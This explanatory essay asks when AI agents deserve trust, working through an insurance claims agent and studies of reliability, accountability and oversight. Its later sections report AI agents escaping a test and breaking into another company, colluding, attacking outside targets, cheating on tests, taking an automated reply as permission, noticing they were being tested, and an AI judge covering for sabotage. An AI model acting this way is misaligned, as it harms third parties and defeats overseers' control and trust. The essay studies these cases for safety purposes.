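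Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and counts a research community's habits and standards among the signs of reliability. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability then provides a "defeasible" reason, one that new evidence can overturn, to use an output in acting and in further thinking. The insurer could act on the agent's finding that a pipe burst suddenly, then reject that finding if a plumber reported years of corrosion.

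### Reliability without morality

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that trying to build morally trustworthy AI is a mistake. In their sense, trusting someone means expecting her to do the right thing for the right reasons. Present AI systems can't recognise a reason as right or wrong, so Dorsch and Deroy think calling them trustworthy misleads people. They also claim that even a machine with real morals would be no easier to use well.

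Dorsch and Deroy use the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It scores each report out of 20 for the long-term likelihood that child welfare services will become involved. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score. Otherwise a staff member decides, and she needs to know when the score is wrong. Dorsch and Deroy ask what would change if a morally perfect person produced the scores instead. Her goodness would not show whether she had given a parent's criminal record the right weight. It also would not help much if the machine had emotions and reported that fear, rather than sadness, had led it to a score of 15, because somebody would still have to find out what it was afraid of.

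Dorsch and Deroy think it would help more to add a second number showing the tool's confidence in its score. A score of 18 at 80 per cent confidence should be treated differently from a score of 18 at 20 per cent. The tool could also show the reasons for its score, for instance by listing a parent's recent drug charges and how far its confidence would fall without them. None of this requires the tool to have a conscience, and Dorsch and Deroy cite experiments in which confidence figures helped people judge when to rely on a system.

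However, their proposal runs together two kinds of figure. One of the scores they recommend, the F1-score, measures a whole model. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive calls that are correct, with recall, the share of real positives that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the claims agent flags 100 claims as fraudulent, 80 of them are, and it misses another 40 frauds. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 80 out of 120, or about 0.67, and its F1-score is about 0.73. The F1-score measures performance across all the claims, so it can't help an assessor tell a doubtful flag from a safe one. She needs a probability for each claim to do that. Dorsch and Deroy mention such probabilities too, but these probabilities are useful only if the agent is well calibrated.

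### Cases unlike the record

The main objection to relying on a track record is that it is weak evidence about cases unlike those it covers. The family screening tool's score tends to rise as allegations accumulate. Parents fighting over custody sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the score can climb even if nothing has happened to the child. Staff can allow for this because they have information about the callers that the software lacks.

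Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. He suggests that reliabilists should measure reliability over a restricted range. That seems right, but the user still has to notice when a case falls outside that range.

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues give a medical example. Software that detects skin cancer has matched or beaten doctors in tests, yet some of these systems perform significantly worse on dark skin. A developer whose test images showed mostly pale skin could report an excellent record in good faith.

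A failure of this kind can barely show in an average. Suppose the claims agent decides 100,000 claims a year with a 1 per cent error rate, and the next year 200 of them concern fires in electric car batteries, which it has never seen before. If it gets all 200 wrong and still errs on 1 per cent of the rest, its overall error rate rises only to about 1.2 per cent, which the insurer might attribute to chance.

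Humphreys has also argued that a rare but egregious mistake can be reason enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable. If the agent refused a flood claim because it mistook the water in the kitchen for a swimming pool, the insurer would reasonably wonder what else it had misunderstood. Reliabilists resist this conclusion because every process makes some mistakes, but a strange error may be evidence that the agent has been getting the ordinary cases right by a method that won't work elsewhere.

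A track record also depends on somebody knowing the right answer. Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained on data for which there is a "ground truth", an independently established correct answer. Many insurance questions have one, such as whether a pipe burst, but there may be none for whether a grieving customer took unreasonably long to report a leak. Even where a right answer exists, the insurer may never learn it, because a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal looks the same in the figures as one who had no valid claim.

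Dorsch and Deroy themselves describe how people trust someone who has no track record. Someone might let his partner cut his hair even though the partner has never cut anyone's hair. He can't call the partner reliable at haircuts, but he knows the partner cares how he would feel about a careless one. He relies on the partner's good character instead of a track record, and Dorsch and Deroy think this often works because good people tend to do their best.

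They deny that AI needs a substitute of this kind. They have in mind systems that engineers can test before use, and they consider it bad engineering to use a system on tasks it wasn't trained for. That rule is sensible for a tool that produces one kind of score, but it is harder to apply to an agent that reads whatever customers send it, because even a thoroughly tested agent will meet combinations of facts that nobody tested.

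### Aims

The argument for judging an agent by its aims starts from these untested cases. On this view, a system deserves trust when its goals fit those of the people affected, because its goals will still guide it in cases that the rules and examples don't cover. An employer relies on a new claims assessor's aims in the same way. The training manual can't cover everything, so the employer wants someone who is trying to settle claims properly and will ask herself what the policy was meant to do.

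An agent's aims might matter more than its track record. For example, an insurer could have two claims agents, one that aims to pay what is owed under each policy and one that aims to avoid complaints. In an ordinary year, customers complain when the insurer cheats them, so the two agents decide every claim alike and have identical records. Then a river floods a town and thousands of people move into temporary shelters, where few of them have the time or energy to dispute a refusal. The first agent keeps paying valid claims, but the second starts refusing them. If the insurer had looked only at their records, it would have had no reason to prefer either agent.

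Good aims don't replace skill. Few people would let a loving but untrained partner remove their appendix. Letting that partner cut their hair is reasonable partly because the worst outcome is a bad haircut.

It also matters whose aims the agent shares. An agent that perfectly shared an insurer's aims might deserve the insurer's trust but not the claimants'. Those who base trust on shared aims therefore usually have to say how the agent should balance conflicting interests, which is a question about fairness that engineering alone can't answer.

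The most serious objection is that nobody can tell what an agent's aims are from its behaviour. The two agents above behaved identically until the flood, and any finite record fits many different goals. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that the objectives a system learns can diverge from the ones its developers intended. He imagines an agent trying to rescue a failed physics simulation on a laboratory's supercomputer. It could make the job finish by loosening the numerical tolerances or by switching off the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A hurried scientist would see a completed job and might conclude that the agent shared her aim of finding out what happens in nature.

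DeBardeleben adds that better foresight wouldn't fix this. An agent that can predict the effects of its actions will cause less accidental damage, but if its objective is wrong, it can also find neater shortcuts whose harms take longer to appear. A claims agent under pressure to clear a backlog might learn that customers often give up after a third request for the same receipt. If it kept making those requests, the backlog would shrink and the monthly report would look good, but only because customers had abandoned their claims.

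A defender of the aims view could answer that employers can't observe a new assessor's aims directly either. But employers judge those aims by what they know of human motives as well as by conduct, and Bostrom warned that this knowledge of motives doesn't carry over to machines. Developers do have some evidence that employers lack, because they chose the agent's training and can put copies of it through staged emergencies or examine its internal workings. So the objection shows that ordinary good conduct can't establish good aims, but leaves open whether other evidence could. Aims still matter, since the agent's aims decided who got paid in the flood.

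### Accountable people

If the insurer can't be sure of the agent's aims, it might do better to ask about the people behind it. In *AI & Global Governance*, a 2018 essay for the United Nations University, Bryson argues that no one should trust AI. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Software isn't our peer, so we can't trust it in this sense.

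Bryson also thinks nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can design a system so that its users know how likely it is to do its task and investigators can find out what happened when it fails. Some people say AI is too complicated for this. She replies that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, even though the brains of the people who run them are far more inscrutable than any machine. Her example is fatal crashes involving driverless cars. She wrote in 2018 that within a week of such crashes, the world had learned what the car perceived and why it acted as it did.

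Records of that quality may be harder to get from a claims agent. A log can show which documents the agent opened and how much it paid, but it may not show why the agent disbelieved a customer. Still, Bryson's proposals don't depend on a complete explanation. She wants developers to record who wrote the code and which data they used, test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. She would hold them liable unless they could prove they had done this.

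The philosopher Giubilini, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, points out that if people can rely on tools but not trust them, they can't distrust them either. In an example he takes from Richard Holton, a rock climber can feel let down by a friend who doesn't bother to pull him up, but not by a rope. By this distinction, the insurer that doubts its AI agent should call the agent unreliable and reserve distrust for whoever sold it.

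Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, considers three objections to limiting trust to people. Some users feel trust towards AI, so denying that they can trust it seems to ignore their experience. People also trust animals and institutions. And it may be unfair to judge a new kind of relationship by the standards of an old one. Drawing on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al replies that trust helps people to overcome their vulnerability to one another, and that it can do so only if the trusted party can respond to being trusted. For example, a friend who learns that someone is counting on her has a new reason to turn up. Animals and institutions may be able to respond in this way, but Al thinks that narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, can't.

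Al's argument applies better to a scoring formula than to an agent that can hold a conversation. If a customer tells the claims agent that she has nowhere to sleep and is depending on it, it might well move her claim to the front of the queue. It is debatable whether the agent would be responding to her trust or only to the words in her message. But Al also wants people to place their trust in those they can hold responsible. The customer can't hold the agent responsible, so she would do better to trust the claims manager, if there is one.

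DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that an organisation loses a deterrent when it replaces that manager with software. An employee who considers hiding a mistake knows she could lose her job for it. The threat is often weak or unfair, but it is present before she acts. An AI system has no career or reputation to protect. When it does harm, engineers may retrain it or switch it off, while the lasting consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. He calls this mismatch the accountability asymmetry.

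It leads him to separate alignment, accountability and liability, which discussions of AI safety tend to merge. Alignment affects how a model behaves. Accountability, as he uses the word, makes a human actor's future depend on what she decides now. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm and pay for it, but it can influence the model only through how those companies choose to use it.

DeBardeleben illustrates this with an incident in July 2026. An agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. He thinks calling this a model going rogue is misleading, since on the available evidence the agent never abandoned the objective its operators had set. They had told it to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied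 on containment that failed. A more obedient model might have helped, but he also wants to know how a test gave software the power to reach another company's systems.

The obvious weakness of relying on accountable people is that redress comes after the harm, if it comes at all. Suppose 500 of the claims agent's 1,000 errors each year are wrongful refusals, and one in five of the customers affected appeals. Even if the insurer decides every appeal correctly, 400 people get nothing. The other 100 may spend a winter without a working kitchen before they are paid. Bryson could reply that the threat of liability makes companies careful beforehand, and no doubt it often does. But a company may also work out that compensating the few who complain is cheaper than improving the agent.

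DeBardeleben accepts the objection and concludes that organisations must build their responsibility into the controls on the agent. The part of a system that proposes an action shouldn't be the only part that approves it. For example, a claims agent might draft each decision, a separate reviewer with access to the original evidence might check the doubtful ones, and the payment system might block anything above a fixed sum unless a person has signed it off. Someone would later review months of decisions for gradual changes that can't be seen in a single claim. If the agent refused 15,000 claims a year and each human check cost £20, checking every refusal would cost £300,000 a year. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many refusals are wrong and how those affect people.

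A second AI isn't necessarily an independent check on the first. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge reviewed the evidence but declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. He presents his proposals as a way to reduce risk, which is much weaker than proving that a system is trustworthy.

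Some researchers think software agents could take part in accountability. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what that would require. They adopt a description of accountability in which a party reports on its conduct, answers questions about it, and then faces a judgement that may include a penalty. They also distinguish between correcting the error, compensating the victim, punishing those responsible and preventing the failure from recurring.

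A claims agent could plausibly preserve its reasons for a refusal, answer a customer's questions about them, correct the decision and pass the lesson to other agents. Punishing it would be more difficult. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder on goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. DeBardeleben answers that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that giving them such preferences could backfire. An agent that feared losing its authority would have a reason to hide its mistakes. For now it seems safer to let the agent help explain decisions and keep the penalties for people.

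### Trust in AI as a separate kind

Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" without attributing goodwill to machines. They describe a stalemate between philosophers who ground trust in motives and those who ground it in performance. The first view makes trust in a machine "conceptual nonsense", in Thomas Metzinger's words, and the second makes trust hard to distinguish from reliance. One performance-based account holds that a doctor trusts a diagnostic system once she is willing to rely on it without gathering more information about what it can do, which would mean that the insurer begins to trust its agent when it stops auditing it.

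Zanotti and colleagues ask what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful for. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Accuracy and resistance to attack both fall under one of them, and the others include privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is a distinct kind of trust that shares a core with trust between people. In both, the trusted party must be reliable, but reliability isn't enough. The person who trusts is vulnerable and wants some further guarantee. When a colleague holds a rickety ladder, the climber's guarantee is that the colleague has a moral duty not to let him fall on purpose. With an AI system, the guarantee is that people have designed and used it within ethical limits.

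Dorsch and Deroy could say that skin cancer software which often fails on dark skin is unreliable for patients who have it, so the software is not the best evidence that reliability is insufficient. A better example might be a claims agent that became more accurate by secretly reading customers' private messages. Customers would have a new reason not to trust it, even though its record had improved.

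Dorsch and Deroy's further reply is that people should use the word "trustworthy" only when it means more than "reliable". Here it also covers requirements such as privacy and fairness, but the insurer could list those by name. Using the same word for both guarantees can also obscure the fact that Jessie has the duty herself, while the agent has only the features its makers gave it. A customer who counts on the agent's fairness is therefore largely counting on its makers.

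### Recourse, explanation and verification

Other researchers focus less on what trust means than on what people need before they can trust a system appropriately. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2024) treats explanation as important for appropriate trust. He had earlier proposed explanation as one of three necessary conditions, along with recourse and verification.

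Recourse means that people can get compensation when a system harms them. Every system fails sometimes, and recourse makes it reasonable to trust one anyway. Recourse doesn't have to involve a lawsuit. New Zealand has a national scheme that covers all residents and visitors for personal injury, and Winikoff suggests that a similar scheme could cover accidents involving autonomous cars.

Explanation means that a person can ask why the system made a decision and get an answer she understands. Winikoff cites a 1981 study by Teach and Shortliffe in which doctors considered the ability to explain advice the most important quality a computer advice system could have, and didn't expect its diagnoses to be perfect. Explanations also support recourse, because a customer who knows why the agent refused her claim can dispute the reason. In the 2024 paper, Winikoff argues that explanations must cover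 a whole system, not just one component. A refusal might result from a slight misreading of a photograph combined with a strict payment rule, and explaining only one of these would leave the customer puzzled.

An AI's explanation may satisfy people without being true. Dorsch and Deroy suggest that developers could train a system to write a summary that looks like a reason. Even a fluent summary may not match the process that produced the decision. An insurer could test for this by changing the fact cited by the AI and checking whether the decision changes.

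For Winikoff, verification should provide assurance that a system has certain key properties in every situation. He doubts that testing alone can do this for complicated systems and recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a property. A track record provides far less assurance, since no record covers every situation. But Winikoff sets aside systems that learn and change over time, and he doesn't claim that his three conditions are sufficient.

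### What each view would demand

The table applies these views, and those that look to the machine's own mind, to the claims agent before it starts work.

| Basis for trust | What the insurer would need before release | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Superior intelligence | Evidence that the agent understands claims better than the best human assessors | It could use that understanding to keep payouts low |
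| Consciousness and empathy | Evidence that the agent has experiences and can model what customers feel, although no agreed test for experience exists | Conscious beings can be cruel, biased or careless |
| Moral agency | Evidence that it can act for moral reasons, which on some accounts requires sentience | A moral agent can choose to do wrong or misread a policy |
| Certainty that it feels nothing | A design to which theories of consciousness hardly apply, and an agent with good grounds for believing that it isn't conscious | It could still resist correction in order to protect its goal |
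| Self-knowledge | Stated confidence that matches its success rate on each kind of claim, and a habit of passing on doubtful ones | It could use what it knows about itself and its auditors to hide errors |
| Track record | Audited error rates for each kind of claim, robustness tests, expert review, and a confidence figure and explanation for each decision | New kinds of claim may arrive, and some errors never come to light |
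| Aims | Evidence beyond ordinary good conduct that it seeks settlements fair to claimants, the insurer and those who pay premiums | The evidence may be misleading, and good aims don't guarantee skill |
| Accountable people | Identifiable people who must answer for its decisions, full logs, proof of careful testing, and controls that can stop or reverse a decision | Customers may suffer before redress arrives, or never complain |
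| Trust in AI as a separate kind | Reliability together with fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight | The requirements can conflict, as when a more accurate model is harder to explain |
| Recourse, explanation and verification | A route to compensation, understandable answers to "why?", and assurance that key properties hold in every situation | The properties that engineers can prove may not be the ones that matter most to customers |

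## Whether more capable systems decide more reliably

Models have become far more capable within a few years, and a model that can do harder work often makes fewer mistakes on ordinary work too. An insurer unhappy with its AI claims agent could therefore wait for a better model. But the new model might be better at difficult claims without being much better at other things a claims department needs: treating the same claim the same way twice, coping with an oddly worded letter, detecting when a claim is beyond its ability, and staying within its authority.

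### Fifteen models on the same tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable systems decide more reliably, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They defined twelve measures of reliability and grouped them under four headings taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

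| Heading | What the measures cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives faulty tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions | Already high for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
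| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures), and a score that combines the two | Calibration clearly better; discrimination mixed |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a stated rule, and how serious the breach is | Far fewer breaches |

The models worked through two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that test a general assistant and may require web searches, attached files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds under a company's rules. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

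Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions to include the kinds of typos and abbreviations real customers use, made tools fail about a fifth of the time, and changed the format of dates and data fields. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model read the transcripts and looked for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, an average of the first three headings, rose only a little. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways and don't always use the same one. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though their advantage in accuracy was larger.

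Older models often expressed high confidence in tasks they had failed, while the confidence of newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, was much closer to their real success rates. On the customer-service tasks, however, models remained severely overconfident. Only the newer Claude models improved there, and only modestly.

Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better discrimination between right and wrong decisions. Suppose the claims agent reports 70 per cent confidence in every decision and gets 70 per cent of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but an assessor can't use its confidence to choose which files to open. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, and some were worse. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks, but from a low base. For most models on those tasks,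 acting only on the most confident answers worked no better than choosing answers at random.

The study covers a small part of what agents do, with only 26 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up for each group of tasks, and a different one might have given different results. They relied on an AI judge to identify when agents broke rules. They also minimized the models' randomness where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

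The overall score probably understates progress, too. It leaves out safety, where newer models improved markedly, because Rabanser and colleagues didn't want good average behaviour to hide a rare disaster. It also includes some robustness measures that had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum. An insurer can learn more from the separate measures than from the average.

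### Erratic and steady errors

The measure of consistent outcomes is simple enough to work through. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its results vary from run to run with a variance of p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)², and the final score averages this over all the tasks:

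consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always ends the same way and 0 if its outcome is as random as a coin toss. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and refuses the identical request on the other two. Here p is 0.6, so the score is only 0.04.

The insurer could choose between two claims agents, each right 90 per cent of the time. The erratic agent has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each claim, so it scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. The steady agent is always right on 90 per cent of claims and always wrong on the rest. It averages 1, because (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² both equal 1.

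Both agents would make about 10,000 errors in a year of 100,000 claims, but the steady agent is easier to supervise. An audit might reveal that all its errors involve handwritten forms. If the insurer sent those 10,000 claims to its staff, at £20 a check, it would spend £200,000 and could leave the other 90,000 to the agent. The erratic agent's errors could be anywhere, so catching them all would mean checking every claim, for £2 million. Its errors would also be harder to investigate, because if staff ran the same claim again, it would come out right nine times in ten.

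The erratic agent's one advantage is that the insurer could run each claim three times and go with the majority. If the runs were independent, the error rate would fall from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. The steady agent would give the same wrong answer three times. Its consistency helps only once somebody has found the pattern in its errors, and until then it wrongly refuses the same group of customers every time.

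The formula's score should be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails also scores 1. As a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0, then rises again as it succeeds more often. Some of the inconsistency in newer models may therefore come from tasks that older models failed every time. Using only five runs also tends to inflate the score. The erratic agent's true score is 0.64, but its measured score would average about 0.71 over many batches of five runs, because an agent that is usually right will often succeed five times in a row and so score 1.

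Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency is still worth measuring because models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that measuring it would be pointless if a model became capable enough to always be right, since it would then also always be consistent.

Some evidence now supports the objection on particular tasks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran several OpenAI models through a simulated attack on a small company's network. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. GPT-6 Astra, its successor, finished all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12. A set-up error had given the two Astra models more access at the start than the researchers intended.

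Greater capability seems to have turned consistent failure into reliable success, at least on this one exercise. But a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would still succeed on 11 attempts in a row about one time in twelve. An insurer would want a much longer run, on much more varied work, before letting an agent settle claims alone.

### Long tasks

A disputed insurance claim might take an agent a hundred steps, from opening the policy to writing the final letter. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. To reach 99 per cent for the whole claim, the agent would need to get each step right 99.99 per cent of the time.

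The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that copies down the wrong policy number may notice that the customer's name doesn't match and correct it, or it may miss the error and make thirty more decisions under the wrong policy. So the calculation can underestimate or overestimate the agent's reliability, depending on how well the agent recovers from mistakes.

Recovery seems to be improving. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. It determines length by timing human experts on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and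 its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted chance is 80 per cent.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's o3, then among the leading models, at around 110 minutes. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

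This is good evidence that capability brings some reliability, in the sense of a higher average success rate. If a model's curve moves towards longer tasks, the model will usually succeed more often at short ones too. But a model with a long 50 per cent horizon can still fail too often for any insurer to accept.

The gap between the horizons shows how gradually success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and an 80 per cent horizon of two hours would, on the same curve, get about 97 per cent of ten-minute tasks right. If claims were like those tasks and took an assessor ten minutes each, the agent would decide nearly 3,000 of its 100,000 claims wrongly. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about three minutes or less. The curve is not very trustworthy at such high success rates, because a few badly designed tasks can distort it, but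 it does show why a horizon of several hours doesn't guarantee reliability on tasks that take minutes.

A horizon can't separate the steady agent from the erratic one either. A model that always solves four-fifths of two-hour tasks and never solves the rest could have the same 80 per cent horizon as a model with an 80 per cent chance on every one. The tasks behind the main estimates come from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task, so the insurer would have to measure for itself how often an agent succeeds on claims.

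### Random failures and systematic ones

The difference between erratic and steady errors also matters to people who worry about much more powerful systems, because a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that does things that make no sense. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

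They split a model's error into bias, which pushes its results in the same wrong direction every time, and variance, which changes from run to run. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". One common way to do the split uses squared error, and it can be applied to the claims agents. The erratic agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time on any one claim. Bias accounts for 0.1², or 0.01, of that 0.10, and variance accounts for 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so 90 per cent of its error is incoherent. The steady agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is zero.

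Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size depended on the experiment. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherent failures.

If that is right, the claims agent would be least predictable on long disputes, where an error would probably also cost the most. Running a dispute several times and comparing the results would help with random errors. It would help less if the agent could send letters and payments during those runs, because the insurer can't take back a letter that a customer has read.

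An agent whose failures vary between runs may still follow a plan within a run, so incoherent failures are less reassuring than they may sound to people who fear AI with a plan. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 29 per cent of attempts at the same task. If each attempt is scored only as a pass or a failure, about 71 per cent of the agent's error would be incoherent. Chance would affect whether it started on the forbidden course, but once it had, it might continue through dozens of sensible steps, and its skill would affect how far it got.

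### Staying within the rules

An agent that keeps trying when a task goes badly may finish more tasks, but may also try things nobody authorised. The clearest example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from their hacking test. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

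Weaker agents could hardly have done this, but the motive doesn't sound like malice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes something similar in more ordinary work. It attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. A claims agent with the same habit might find a manager's password in an old email and use it to clear the backlog.

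AISI also had an incident during a test in which it gave agents live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had authorised the agents to attack only simulated networks, but some acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI counted 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

AISI then tested for this kind of conduct in a simulation, with other AI models generating the result of every action so that no real system was within reach. It gave models difficult security exercises, told them that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as though internet access had been left on by accident. The filters were off again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software that wasn't part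 of the exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and Astra in 29.2 per cent.

On that test, the more capable models behaved worse, but the rates depend a good deal on the instructions. In AISI results that OpenAI published with the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This could give an insurer some comfort, but only if it could anticipate every rule the model would need.

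Astra also often asked for permission, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a human employee did the same, it would be hard to excuse as a misunderstanding.

It is hard to know what Astra would have done outside a simulation. It frequently considered the possibility that its surroundings were fake, and sometimes spotted real flaws in them. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks for real.

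Later in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards against help with riskier cyber tasks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards limit what users can get from the model, which is a separate matter from whether it stays within limits on its own work.

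### Why newer models also look better behaved

OpenAI's own tests of the same two models produced very different results. OpenAI put the models in simulated workplaces, with messaging, email and sales software, and gave them deliberately ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4 per cent. When OpenAI added its usual policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 per cent.

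In another test, the models met a barrier such as a refusal of access. Sol looked for a way around it 64 per cent of the time, and Astra 19 per cent. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. But its lower rates of seeking workarounds and of flagged misconduct fit what Rabanser and colleagues found on their customer-service tasks, where the most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules.

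OpenAI has a stake in these results, but it built some of the tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't simply have learned to pass those. A more serious problem is that the possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found even higher rates in its own trials of Astra and concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour in those trials was not substantial evidence either way.

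Other results show no clear trend. AISI records how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests by taking forbidden shortcuts to the answer. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. Such cheating can inflate a model's score if nobody catches it.

These findings are compatible because they come from different situations. OpenAI's workplace tests always included a safe way to finish the job. AISI's exercises were so hard that an honest attempt would usually fail, and the forbidden route looked like a way to succeed. It seems plausible that training has made newer models better at respecting ordinary limits, but that their persistence still leads them to break limits when they are stuck. However, OpenAI's test of the hardest hacking problems counts against this explanation. OpenAI planted a forbidden target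 in that test, and Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

Some of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may also reflect greater skill, because AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks, and a model that tries and fails scores the same as one that never tries. Greater skill probably doesn't explain all of the rise, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in a wider range of unsanctioned activity, and at a higher rate, than the older models.

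For an organisation that uses such a model, the damage from each breach matters as much as the frequency of breaches. Suppose an insurer's old claims agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of claims, at an average cost of £100 per breach. Its replacement does so in only 0.5 per cent, but at an average cost of £1,000, because it can do more with the insurer's systems. Over 100,000 claims, the old agent's breaches cost £200,000 and the new agent's cost £500,000. Although the new agent breaks rules a quarter as often, the insurer is worse off unless it also limits what the agent can access.

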